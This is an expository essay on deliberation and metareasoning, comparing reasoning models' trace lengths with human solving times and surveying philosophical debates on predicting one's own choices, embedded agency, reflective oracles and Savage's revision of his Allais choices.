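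In the second letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the traces of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They used five effort conditions, including one with no trace. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six tasks. The model also wrote about as many tokens for one-digit sums as for two-digit sums, though people took longer over the two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suggested that the training data paired harder problems with longer demonstrations, so models may just reproduce that pattern.

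De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy, and that their length follows the main dimensions of a problem's complexity. They attributed the long traces for trivial sums to a floor effect at the easy end of the scale.

Both sides can be right, because they are making different claims. If a trace doesn't improve the answer, the model is wasting tokens by the standard of metareasoning, but trace length could still predict human times. On whether the match comes from copying long demonstrations, Hu and Wang cite a study of distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate another's traces. The original models' trace lengths had an average correlation of 0.64 with human times, compared with 0.34 for the imitators. If copying produced the match, the imitators' correlation should have been higher.

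In a letter, Hu raised the possibility that a trace might help a model produce an answer, because the tokens already written affect the ones that follow, without recording the computation behind it. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace can predict how much effort people's thinking takes without being a faithful record, just as people's spoken accounts of their thinking need not be. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation is probably non-linguistic.

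Hu's worry also affects the measurement itself. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* reports that models sometimes keep writing after they have settled on an answer, and that how often they do so varies with the difficulty of the task. This was found using probes, which read information out of a network's internal activity. Stopping the models once they had settled on an answer saved up to 68 percent of tokens with little loss of accuracy. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a study in which 30 to 60 percent of the steps in models' traces had minimal causal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. A token count therefore includes both deliberation and text that comes after it or makes no difference to it, in proportions that may vary with the kind of problem.

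### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang tested whether the match with human times depends on a model's effort setting. They ran gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high effort on all the tasks except ARC. Within tasks, the correlations with human times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, and their average hardly changed between settings. Across tasks, the correlation was about 0.89 at every setting. Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its effort over problems, and that the setting only limits the total.

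This may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. On arithmetic, the traces were about as long at high effort as at low effort, and on the other tasks the differences were modest. Hu and Wang say that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the effort setting had failed to change the traces. Their test for an effect of effort was also inconclusive, with only 12 pairs of correlations in each comparison.

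Their arithmetic results are more persuasive. They compared addition with subtraction, sums that need carrying with sums that don't, three numbers with two, and two digits with one. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the version that is harder for people took more tokens. Carrying slowed people significantly when the problems were written in digits but not when they were written in words, and the larger model's traces showed the same pattern, which a general habit of wordiness would not produce. However, the 48 comparisons overlap a good deal because they reuse the same problems at nearly identical settings. The tally also gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one, so it is compatible with Vankov and colleagues' finding that one-digit and two-digit sums took similar numbers of tokens.

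### Solved and failed attempts

All these studies compare one problem with another. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, also compared different attempts at the same problem. Wang distinguishes registering difficulty (deliberating longer on harder problems) from allocating deliberation (distributing further work once a problem has proved hard). Two choosers could register difficulty alike even if one abandons hopeless attempts early and the other never does.

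Wang reanalysed the data that de Varda and colleagues had released, along with the larger human datasets behind it. The main test used 400 ARC puzzles, which people had attempted 4,091 times. For the five reasoning models with enough data, the correlation between trace length and human time across puzzles was between 0.16 and 0.30, well below the average of 0.57 for all tasks but reliably positive. For DeepSeek-V3, which writes no separate reasoning trace, the correlation was −0.05. So the reasoning models tended to write somewhat longer traces for puzzles that took people longer.

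To study allocation, Wang had to remove the effect of difficulty, because hard puzzles take longer and also fail more often. The method was a regression with item fixed effects, which gives every puzzle its own baseline:

log t = α + β·c + λ·(c × M) + agent + item + error

Here t is the length of an attempt, in seconds for people and tokens for models. c is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and M is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The agent term accounts for some agents being slower or wordier in general, and the item term is the puzzle's baseline. β measures how much longer people's successful attempts are than their failed ones on the same puzzle, and λ, called the interaction, measures how far the models depart from that. Because the equation uses logarithms, it compares ratios, so it doesn't matter that seconds and tokens are different units.

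The interaction was −0.66 (95 percent confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50), so the ratio of solved length to failed length was about half as large for models as for people.

When the two groups are fitted separately, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 percent longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, whereas the models' failed traces were about 31 percent longer than their successful ones. For example, if people who fail a certain puzzle typically spend 100 seconds on it, those who solve it spend about 127. If a model's successful trace for that puzzle has 10,000 tokens, a failed one has about 13,100.

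On any given puzzle, people spend more time when they succeed than when they fail. Comparing all attempts together would have missed this, because people solve easy puzzles often and quickly, which lowers the average time of their successes and almost cancels the difference.

People built their answers by editing a grid. Wang also found that among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people evidently gave up early while others worked hard and still failed. The models' failed traces contained more hedging words, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of similar length.

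People may take longer on successful attempts at ARC puzzles partly because they have to fill in the whole answer grid, which someone who gives up can skip. The token counts for the reasoning models exclude the final answer, so they don't include a comparable step. When Wang adjusted for the number of edits, the extra time on successful human attempts fell by about half, from 0.24 to 0.13 in log units. The remaining difference is still in the opposite direction to the one found in the models.

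### How far the contrast holds

Wang found a similar contrast in intuitive judgements about short stories, with an interaction of −0.41. The models' traces were again longer when they failed. People took longer when they succeeded, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant.

Relational reasoning was the exception. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer for both, with slopes of 0.42 for people and 0.31 for models. In a single regression, the slope was 0.47 for people but −0.50 for models, an interaction of −0.97.

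The sign changed because the joint regression assumes that each problem has the same baseline for people and models. There were about 13,500 human attempts and only 348 model attempts, so the human data largely determined those baselines. If a problem is unusually hard for models but not for people, the regression will attribute the models' failures to their long traces instead of to the problem's difficulty. Each model also made only five to eight errors on this task. The figure of −0.97 therefore deserves little weight. The ARC result is more reliable because the separate and joint analyses agree on its direction.

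The released human data also carry no participant identifiers, so Wang could not follow one person from puzzle to puzzle. Perhaps nobody adjusts their persistence, and conscientious people simply work longer and solve more. For the models, the data contain only one answer from each model to each problem, so the pooled result compares different models on the same puzzle. It can't show that a given model would write more when it failed a puzzle than when it solved the same one. The four models with the most data also failed 80 to 95 percent of the ARC puzzles they answered, so their successes were few and perhaps unusual.

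### Longer traces for harder tasks

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, looked for resource-rational behaviour in models without comparing them with people. They gave models a list of 3 to 16 switches and a record of trials showing which switches were on and whether an outcome occurred. They also gave the models the logical rule, for example that the outcome occurs when both of two switches are on, and the task was to work out which two switches mattered.

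One strategy is to test each pair of switches against all the trials. Another is to go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that each one rules out, which requires keeping track of the pairs that remain. With 16 switches there are 120 pairs. Suppose eight switches are on in a trial and the outcome occurs. Only the 28 pairs among those eight remain if the rule is "both on", compared with 64 pairs if the rule is "exactly one on" (XOR). Elimination is therefore much more useful under the "both on" rule.

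The models behaved roughly as this suggests, mostly testing pairs when there were few switches and shifting towards elimination as the number grew. Under XOR and its opposite, the DeepSeek models shifted less towards it, and Alibaba's Qwen models hardly used it. DeepSeek-R1's output also grew steadily with the number of switches and trials, and was longer for XOR. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality can emerge without any reward for saving computation.

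The growth in length is poor evidence for that, since any program that checks every pair takes longer when there are more pairs. The change of strategy is better evidence, but the researchers never measured how much effort either strategy took. They saw that the models avoided elimination under XOR and inferred that it wasn't worth the effort there. Another language model classified the strategies, and it agreed with human labels 86 percent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that longer traces might instead reflect a network's difficulty in keeping track of many things at once.

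Lee and colleagues' *Critical Thinking* (2025) supports that last possibility. It found that for a given task, a correct answer is most likely at a certain trace length and less likely beyond it. Traces were longer for problems with more successive changes to track, but not for problems with more possible states. Discarding answers whose traces were far from the best length improved accuracy. A model that keeps writing may therefore have passed the point where it should have stopped.

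### Newer models

The direct comparisons with people all use models from 2025, and Wang's sample includes no closed commercial system. The evidence on newer and closed models is indirect because it doesn't include how long people took on the same problems.

Two studies of AI models found patterns similar to Wang's. *How AI agents search*, published in October 2026, found that agents answering questions with a search engine usually had shorter and less repetitive traces when they were right, though the effects were small and some agents were exceptions. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, which tested models on oral surgery exam questions, OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.0 seconds on questions it got right and 2.5 seconds on those it got wrong. Wang's regression separates failure from difficulty, but neither of these studies does, so harder questions alone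 could explain both results.

The evidence on effort settings is mixed. *Much Ado about Prompting* used GPT-5.4 to classify text messages and found no significant improvement from any step between low and extra-high effort, much as Vankov and colleagues would expect. But *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* found that GPT-5's reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium. More effort also made the strongest models less sensitive to nudges, such as a preselected option. The setting therefore greatly changes how much GPT-5 thinks, and Hu and Wang's view of the setting as a ceiling that hardly matters may apply only to the gpt-oss models.

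### One rule, different costs

Wang's result is compatible with a shared stopping rule, because one rule can produce both patterns. Suppose solving a puzzle is worth 100 points. After two steps of thought, a chooser has a 50 percent chance of having found a promising lead. With a lead, three more steps will solve the puzzle 80 percent of the time. Without one, eight more steps will solve it 10 percent of the time. The chooser continues only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for the remaining steps.

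| | Each step costs 10 points | Each step costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| With a lead | Continues | Continues |
| Without a lead | Gives up | Continues |
| Puzzles solved | 40% | 45% |
| Average length when solved | 5 steps | 5.6 steps |
| Average length when failed | 2.5 steps | 9.1 steps |

Failed attempts are short when each step of thinking takes a lot of effort, because the chooser abandons most of them as soon as success looks unlikely. If each step takes little effort, the chooser keeps going even when the chance of success is small, so failed attempts are long. The results in the first column resemble those of the people Wang studied, and the results in the second resemble those of the reasoning models.

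One natural explanation is that thinking takes up a volunteer's time, whereas training that rewards only correct answers, as *Are More Tokens Rational?* describes for DeepSeek-R1, doesn't penalize extra tokens. But Wang discusses two other explanations, and both fit the example. A chooser that loses 10 points a step but wrongly believes it has a 90 percent chance without a lead will also continue, and will produce exactly the figures in the second column. So will a chooser whose training gave it a bonus of 9 points for every step it wrote, a version of Hu's suggestion that training may reward features of the trace as well as the answer. The lengths of solved and failed attempts are therefore not enough to distinguish between a low penalty per step, overconfidence about progress and a reward for length.

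Wang proposes running the same model on the same problem many times, with a randomly assigned token budget for each run, and measuring how often it succeeds at each budget. In the example, this would show that one in ten of the attempts without a lead succeed because of the extra eight steps. The experiment wouldn't measure what the model expected further thought to achieve, so researchers could also stop some runs partway and ask the model to estimate its chance of success. An estimate near 90 percent would point to overconfidence, and one near 10 percent would point to little penalty for extra steps or a reward for length.

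The common rule also makes a testable prediction: if a developer retrains the model with a larger penalty on tokens, the model should first abandon attempts that have no lead and leave the promising ones mostly unchanged. In the example, raising the penalty from 1 point to 10 reverses which attempts are longer, so the model's pattern matches the human one. If all its traces shrink by the same proportion instead, the model has learned to write less without learning when to stop. De Sabbata and colleagues' length penalty had roughly that effect on the larger of their two models.

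## Can a chooser predict its own choice?

Someone weighing two job offers may be fairly sure, before she has finished deliberating, that she will take the one nearer home. She then has an act credence, which is a degree of belief about which of one's own options one will choose. Some philosophers hold that nobody can rationally have act credences while deliberating, though they allow credences about other people's choices and about one's own choices next year. If they are right, an onlooker may assign a probability to her choice but she may not, and a formal account of her deliberation has to leave that probability out. A program that can read its own code, by contrast, could apparently work out what it will do. The dispute therefore bears on whether deliberation has the same formal structure in people and machines.

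### The case against act credences

The philosopher Isaac Levi coined the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes two versions of it. The weak thesis is that a chooser cannot be certain which option she will choose, and the strong thesis is that she cannot have any credence about it. Levi and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defend the strong thesis, mainly with an argument about bets.

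If someone is 70 percent confident of rain, $7 is a fair price for a bet that pays $10 if it rains. Now suppose that a diner values a glass of red wine at $6 and a glass of white at $4, and a friend offers her a bet that pays $10 if she orders the red. At a price of $9.90 she can buy the bet, order the red and finish 10 cents ahead. The same goes for any price below $10, so her fair price is the whole $10, however unsure she felt a minute ago. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, builds on this result:

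1. A credence that guides choice is a fair betting rate, meaning the fair price of a bet divided by what it pays.
2. A chooser in control of her act should pay up to the full prize for a bet that she will choose the option she prefers. Her betting rate for that option is 1.
3. If she has act credences, she is therefore certain that she will choose the option she prefers.
4. An option that she is certain she won't choose is not open to her.
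5. Only the preferred option is then open, so the rule "choose the best option" has nothing to rule out.
6. A rule of rational choice must sometimes rule something out, so a deliberating chooser should not have act credences.

Levi claims that a chooser who has act credences and accepts the usual link between credences and bets has no use for rules of choice. He does not claim that act credences are contradictory.

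Spohn's 1977 version compares two bets at the same odds. Suppose the friend offers bets on the white wine instead, one that costs $10 and pays $15 and another that costs $2 and pays $3. These should be equally good bets for someone with a settled credence that she will order white. But the larger bet adds $5 to the value of the white, enough to make it better than the red, while the smaller adds only $1, which isn't enough. She should therefore take the larger bet and refuse the smaller. Only the size of the gain matters, so there is no betting rate for her credence to match. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) find the same problem in Frank Ramsey's original theory, which defined credences through bets. A bet on one's own act adds a prize to that act, so taking it reveals a preference rather than a degree of belief.

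Spohn also argues that act credences are useless. The expected utility formula uses credences about what will happen if the chooser takes an option, but not her credence that she will take it. She picks the option she likes most, however probable that choice was, so a theorist has no reason to attribute an act credence to her.

An idea about freedom underlies both arguments. Ramsey remarked in 1929 that I am not trying to discover whether I will do something, because I have the power to make it true or false. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) illustrates the difference between predicting and deciding with a volunteer whose brain contains a chip that lets neuroscientists control her thoughts. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. She can predict the walk from this evidence, but a decision to walk would rest on reasons for walking.

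### Credences without bets

Rabinowicz grants that people have no ordinary betting rates for their own options. He concludes that bets are a poor way to measure people's confidence about what they will choose, not that they have no such confidence. Hájek gives an example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake until dawn. The bet would make him less likely to fall asleep, but he was still confident before it was offered.

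Rabinowicz designs a bet that would not influence the choice. The diner agrees to either buy or sell a $10 bet that she will order red, at a stated price c, with no idea which the other party will demand. Because she may end up on either side, she gains no motive to order either wine. If her credence in ordering red is 0.7, buying is worth $7 − c to her and selling is worth c − $7. A cautious chooser who judges the deal by the worse of these values will accept only when c is $7, which reveals her credence. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty about the other party is rare, so this is a proof of principle rather than a practical test.

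He also attacks Levi's second premise. Someone who is willing to buy the bet and order the red together is not necessarily willing to buy the bet by itself. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be glad to change lanes and accelerate, but she shouldn't accelerate if she might not change lanes. Levi replies that the chooser controls both acts, so she has no reason to doubt that she will do both. Levi is right about an ideal chooser, but the premise then assumes the certainty that the argument was meant to derive.

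Hájek points out that someone can be certain she will choose rationally before she knows which option is rational. She deliberates to find out. The translator in the earlier example has a safe job worth $50 and a contract still to read. She knows that she will take the better job and that the contract has an even chance of making job B the better one. So her credence that she will take B should be 0.5, and she needs that number to work out what reading the contract is worth.

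Levi could answer that the choice of job still lies in the future while she is deciding whether to read, and he allows credences about future choices. But most real deliberation is a series of such steps, so his thesis would apply only to the last one, when nothing remains to work out.

Credences about one's own acts are also useful. Rabinowicz suggests that a chooser can save effort by giving less thought to options she is unlikely to take. Hájek adds that act credences constrain other credences. If he believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq on holiday, he can't have a credence that she will worry without having the same credence that he will go. Under the strong thesis, he would have to suspend both credences until he had booked.

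### Looking through the question

Hájek also argues that a chooser usually knows more about her own inclinations than any onlooker does, so it would be strange if the onlooker could have a credence about her choice and she could not. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) reply with an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran. A person asked whether she believes that it is raining looks at the weather rather than examining her beliefs. Moran calls the question about her belief transparent, because she looks through it to the question about the world.

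Intentions work the same way. In Liu and Price's example, the owner of a guest house asks a guest whether she will have toast today and whether she expects to order it tomorrow. The guest answers the first question by deciding and the second by forecasting. If the owner asks whether she expects to order toast *today*, she can't answer with a forecast while she is making up her mind, because the question becomes whether to have toast. Deciding is how she will come to know what she is going to do.

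Liu and Price also don't consider the gap this leaves in her credences irrational. Deliberation is a kind of updating, and any updating that takes time leaves such gaps. An airport arrivals board, for example, shows no time for a flight while its flaps are turning.

They also argue that much of the dispute is about words. The philosopher James Joyce rejects Levi's slogan and holds that an intention partly consists of a self-fulfilling belief about what one will do. Yet Joyce agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, and that a free chooser may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. In a reply to Hájek, Vavova states the crowding-out thesis in nearly the same terms, as a ban on taking such evidence into account.

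This settles a good deal, but the ban is too broad, because evidence about what I am likely to do can also be evidence about the world outside me. When it is, I risk choosing badly if I ignore it.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the standard example in 1978, and Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, quotes it in full. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death's appointment book, drawn up weeks ago from highly reliable predictions, lists a city, and the man dies if and only if he is in that city. If he notices that he is inclined to flee, he has reason to think the book lists Aleppo, which is a reason to stay. If he is then inclined to stay, he has reason to think it lists Damascus.

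Brian Skyrms modelled this kind of deliberation in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). The chooser begins in a state of indecision, which is a list of act credences that add up to 1. The status quo is the average of the options' expected utilities, weighted by those credences. An option is attractive to the extent that it beats the status quo:

Cov(A) = max(EU(A) − status quo, 0)

Cov is short for covetability. *Deliberation Dynamics* (wo, 2008), an online simulator of Skyrms's model, uses the Nash rule to move the credences:

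P′(A) = (k·P(A) + Cov(A)) / (k + sum of Cov)

P(A) is the current credence in choosing A, P′(A) is the next one, and the sum runs over all the options. A larger k makes the credences change more slowly. The rule is one of a family of rules that, in Skyrms's phrase, "seek the good". These rules raise the credence of an option only if it currently looks better than the status quo. *Dynamic Deliberation* (1993) notes that they also raise the combined credence of all the options that look better than the status quo.

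Suppose survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, and k is 10. Suppose also that the man's credence that Death waits in a city equals his credence that he will go there. He starts 80 percent sure that he will flee to Aleppo. Aleppo then has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and Damascus has 0.8 × 10 = 8. The expected utility of the status quo is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2, so Cov is 0 for Aleppo and 4.8 for Damascus. His new credence that he will go to Aleppo is (10 × 0.8 + 0) / (10 + 4.8), or about 0.54.

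| Step | Credence in Aleppo | EU of Aleppo | EU of Damascus | Cov of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 4.80 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 0.09 |

The credence tends to 0.50, where both cities have an expected utility of 5 and he has no reason to favour either. This is a deliberational equilibrium, a point that further deliberation leaves unchanged. If he revised his credence more hastily, he might never reach it. With k at 1, his credence in Aleppo jumps from 0.80 to 0.14, then to 0.88, and keeps swinging.

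The man uses his act credence as evidence of where Death probably is, and this changes the expected utility of going to each city. He doesn't commit Joyce's fallacy, since he never reasons that he should flee because he probably will. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) describes this as a feedback loop that runs from acts to states of the world, then to expected utilities, and back to acts.

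The loop doesn't specify how to calculate the utilities. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if he predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that she would also take an open box containing $1,000. Causal decision theory uses her current credence about what is already in the closed box, so taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, and her credence that she will take both climbs towards 1. Evidential decision theory uses her credence about the contents given each act. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, taking only the closed box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. As long as those conditional credences stay fixed, deliberation nearly always moves her towards taking only the closed box. Levi would dismiss the example because setting it up requires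 the act credences that he forbids.

### What the end point recommends

At 0.50 the man still has to choose a city, and the equilibrium doesn't determine which one. He also can't just pick the city with the larger credence. Suppose that the journey to Aleppo makes going there worth 1 point less. The two cities are then equally good when his credence that he will go to Aleppo is 0.45, since each is worth 4.5. He ends up thinking that he will probably stay, but he has no more reason to stay than to go.

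Armendt compares his own view with two others. Frank Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational person is always at the equilibrium, and that acting from it amounts to performing a mixed act that gives each city the probability the person assigns to it. Joyce requires a chooser to use all available free information before acting. The chooser's own changing inclinations are free information, so he should deliberate until they stop changing and then pick either city.

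Armendt accepts neither requirement. He thinks the right act at any moment is the one with the highest expected utility given one's beliefs at that moment. If the man had to choose the moment he was 80 percent sure he would go to Aleppo, he should stay in Damascus. If he has time to keep deliberating, he will probably reach the tie. Anyone who foresees this can skip the deliberation and just pick. This view fits metareasoning better than the other two do, because a man who will end up indifferent gains little by deliberating first.

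Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria* raises a harder problem. The value of 5 at the equilibrium assumes that Death can't foresee the result of the man's indecision. If Death can, an undecided man is certain to die, and his state is worth 0. He still doesn't know where Death is waiting, so a firm decision for either city seems to offer an even chance of survival. But once he makes that decision, the other city looks better, so no act or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz considers a case in which Death always foresees the result of indecision but foresees a firm decision only 60 percent of the time. He finds it tempting to choose either city firmly and accept a 40 percent chance of survival, but he isn't sure what the general rule should be.

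### Programs that reason about themselves

A program can contain a complete description of its own code. But if it tries to predict its choice by running a copy of that code, the copy has to run another copy, and so on without end. It could instead try to prove what follows from each option without running the code. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to agents that are part of the world they reason about, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain how this can go wrong even when the choice is between a $5 note and a $10 note.

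In a simple version of this five-and-ten problem, the program is given its own code and the rules of its surroundings. It has a list of claims about what it would get for taking each note. It tries to prove them in order and acts on the first one it proves. Suppose the list begins with a silly claim, S: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing."

1. If S has a proof, the program will find it and take the $5.
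2. In that case S is true. The program does get $5, and it does not take the $10. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false.
3. The program can follow this reasoning from its own code, so it can prove that if S is provable, then S is true.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, states that a system able to prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
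5. So S has a proof. Given enough time to search, the program finds it and takes the $5.

Every step of the proof is valid. The mistake is in the program's design, which lets it treat a fact about what it will do as a fact about what the $10 is worth. Joyce's fallacy has the same structure, except that a person would be relying on a hunch instead of a proof.

One remedy is called playing chicken with the universe. Before it looks at payoffs, the program searches for a proof that it will not take some option, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that option. The rules of the surroundings already imply that taking the $10 yields $10, so a proof of S would also give a proof that the program does not take the $10. The program would then take the $10 and make the proved statement false, which cannot happen if the mathematics is sound. So no proof of S can exist within reach of that first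 search. The remedy in effect implements Levi's weak thesis, since the program must never be certain of its choice before making it.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, who does the opposite of whatever anyone predicts. A machine predicts his acts with 99 percent accuracy as long as he doesn't see its predictions. But any prediction it shows him will be wrong, however much information it has about him. The argument has the same structure as Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Bob is also an exception to Joyce's rule, because if he enjoys defying predictions, his expectation about his own act is a good reason to act otherwise.

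### Predictions that leave room for chance

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoid this contradiction in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. The oracle in this paper answers questions of the form "Does program M output 1 with a probability above p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. If M always finishes, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below p. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any bias.

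Suppose the man in Damascus is a program. It asks the oracle whether its own probability of going to Aleppo is above 0.5, then stays in Damascus if the answer is yes and goes to Aleppo if it is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always answered yes, because the program would never go to Aleppo, and also wrong if it always answered no, because the program would always go. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program goes to Aleppo with a probability of exactly 0.5, the only case in which the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

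Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some set of oracle answers is consistent for all such programs at once. Any setting of the oracle's answers fixes how the programs behave, and their behaviour fixes which answers are acceptable. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees a setting that is acceptable given the behaviour it produces. The proof requires that the oracle can randomise. If it could answer only yes or no, the required answer would jump from one to the other, with no value in between that fits the behaviour it produces. The paper also shows that agents that use the oracle to calculate expected utilities will play a Nash equilibrium against one another, meaning that none could do better by changing its own strategy alone.

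In the simple case, Skyrms's man and the oracle's program both arrive at 0.50. With a 1-point penalty for the journey, both arrive at 0.45 if the program asks the oracle about 0.45 instead of 0.5. The oracle then answers yes 55 percent of the time. For both the man and the program, a prediction of the act affects the act, and the fixed point is where the prediction and the act agree. Levi's strong thesis would exclude this structure from both.

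But the number is a credence for Skyrms, while for the program it is a real chance, produced by the oracle's random answers. Skyrms's man could leave the equilibrium by any means he liked, including always picking the city that comes first in the alphabet. Skyrms also describes a path to the fixed point, though a chooser who moves too fast may miss it. The theorem about oracles guarantees that a fixed point exists but does not show how to reach it. A reflective oracle is a standard for self-prediction that no ordinary computer could meet, because the computer would have to answer questions that no program can answer in general.

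The more recent *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, develops a theory of agents that learn to predict their own actions along with their observations, and so are uncertain about themselves as part of the world. Such an agent can treat its own behaviour as evidence about others that run similar algorithms, so it can cooperate in ways that agents without self-prediction can't. Its act credences are ordinary credences learned from data, much as Hájek thinks a person's can be.

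### Running the chooser in advance

A predictor can copy a program and run the copy first, which nobody can do with a person. If the program is deterministic and the copy receives the same input, the prediction will always be right. (Copies also complicate the question of who the chooser is.) Predictions about a person have to rely on her habits, what she has said and how similar people behave, so they are only statistical.

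This makes Schwarz's problem a practical one for machines. Many programs that seem to choose at random use a formula to generate numbers from a stored value, called a seed. Someone who copies the program and its seed can predict what it will choose. If Death had such a copy, a program in Damascus that chose this way would meet him every time. A man using the same method would escape half the time if Death knew only his habits. The program can have the same chance of escape only by using randomness that the predictor cannot copy, such as noise read from a physical device at the last moment.

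Language models fall somewhere in between. A company can run its model on the same request a thousand times before anyone relies on the answer. If the model picks its words partly at random, the company can learn from those runs how often the model will choose each option, but not what it will choose next time, unless the company also controls the random numbers. The model doesn't ordinarily read its own weights while it answers, and it would struggle to learn much from those billions of numbers if it did. It has to estimate its choice from what it has learned about itself and from the reasoning it has written so far, and only experiments can show how accurate its estimates are. Its developer can therefore predict its choices far better than anyone can predict a person's, but the model may be no better than the diner at predicting its own next choice.

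## Revising a choice that breaks a principle one accepts

A chooser who predicts her own choice correctly may still decide afterwards that it was a mistake. Economists have studied such changes of mind by showing people that their choices break an axiom and then letting them choose again. If such reflection reliably moved both people and machines towards the axioms, they would share a standard that they themselves accepted.

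### Savage's correction

In May 1952 the statistician Leonard Savage presented his axioms for expected utility at a conference in Paris. During a lunch break Maurice Allais asked him to respond to two hypothetical choices, and Savage's answers broke his own axioms. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, examine how he then reasoned his way out. The standard version of the choices, put in terms of a hundred numbered tickets, is this:

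| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1,000,000 |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million | $1,390,000 |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 | $110,000 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 | $500,000 |

Savage chose A over B and D over C, as many people do. This breaks independence because, as Weber notes in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, the two problems differ only in an 89 percent chance of $1 million that A and B share.

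On reflection, Savage noticed that his choice would make no difference if one of tickets 12 to 100 came up. He therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11 and asked himself whether he would rather have a guaranteed prize or ten chances in eleven of a prize five times as large. He preferred the guaranteed prize, so he kept A and switched from D to C. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) quotes his verdict that he had "corrected an error".

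Savage was relying on the sure-thing principle, which says that events in which both options pay the same should not affect the choice between them. Baccelli and Hartmann note in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that he introduced it only informally, to motivate his formal axioms. The principle doesn't determine which answer to change. Savage could also have kept D and switched from A to B, which would have raised his expected payoff by $390,000. The switch he made lowered it by the same amount, and his only reason for it was his taste for the certain prize.

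In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would revise their choices as Savage had. They gave 29 people Allais problems with hypothetical payoffs, showed them arguments against their choices, and let them choose again. Few changed their answers, and most of those who had broken the principle went on breaking it.

The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed in 2010 that such reactions should define rationality. On his definition, behaviour is rational for a person if she does not regret it once someone has explained it to her. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, point out that this makes rationality subjective, since one person may regret a choice that another defends. Savage's first answers were irrational for him but rational for the people who stood by the same answers in 1974. Awkwardly, the definition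 also counts someone as rational if she keeps her choice because she didn't follow the explanation.

### Accepting a rule, breaking it and choosing what to give up

Nielsen and Rehbeck built an experiment that separates accepting an axiom from obeying it. They recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and tested six axioms. Two were transitivity and independence. The others were:

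- stochastic dominance: if one lottery gives at least as good a chance of beating any given sum, choose it
- independence of irrelevant alternatives: an option chosen from three is still chosen when one of the other two disappears
- branch independence: replacing one shared part of two lotteries with another shared part does not change the choice, which is the principle at stake in the Allais problems
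- consistency: choose the same way when the same pair comes up again

In the first stage, participants saw each axiom as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries. They decided whether to have the axiom applied as a rule to their choices or to choose for themselves. If someone accepted transitivity and then picked lottery A over B and B over C, they would automatically get A over C. The researchers paid each participant for one randomly drawn decision, so accepting a rule could affect their earnings.

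The researchers also offered a reversed version of every axiom as a control. Under reversed transitivity, for example, someone who prefers the first lottery to the second and the second to the third would choose the third over the first. If people accepted rules to please the experimenter or to save effort, they should have accepted the reversed axioms too. Participants accepted the real axioms about 85 percent of the time, with little variation between axioms, and the reversed ones about 10 percent of the time.

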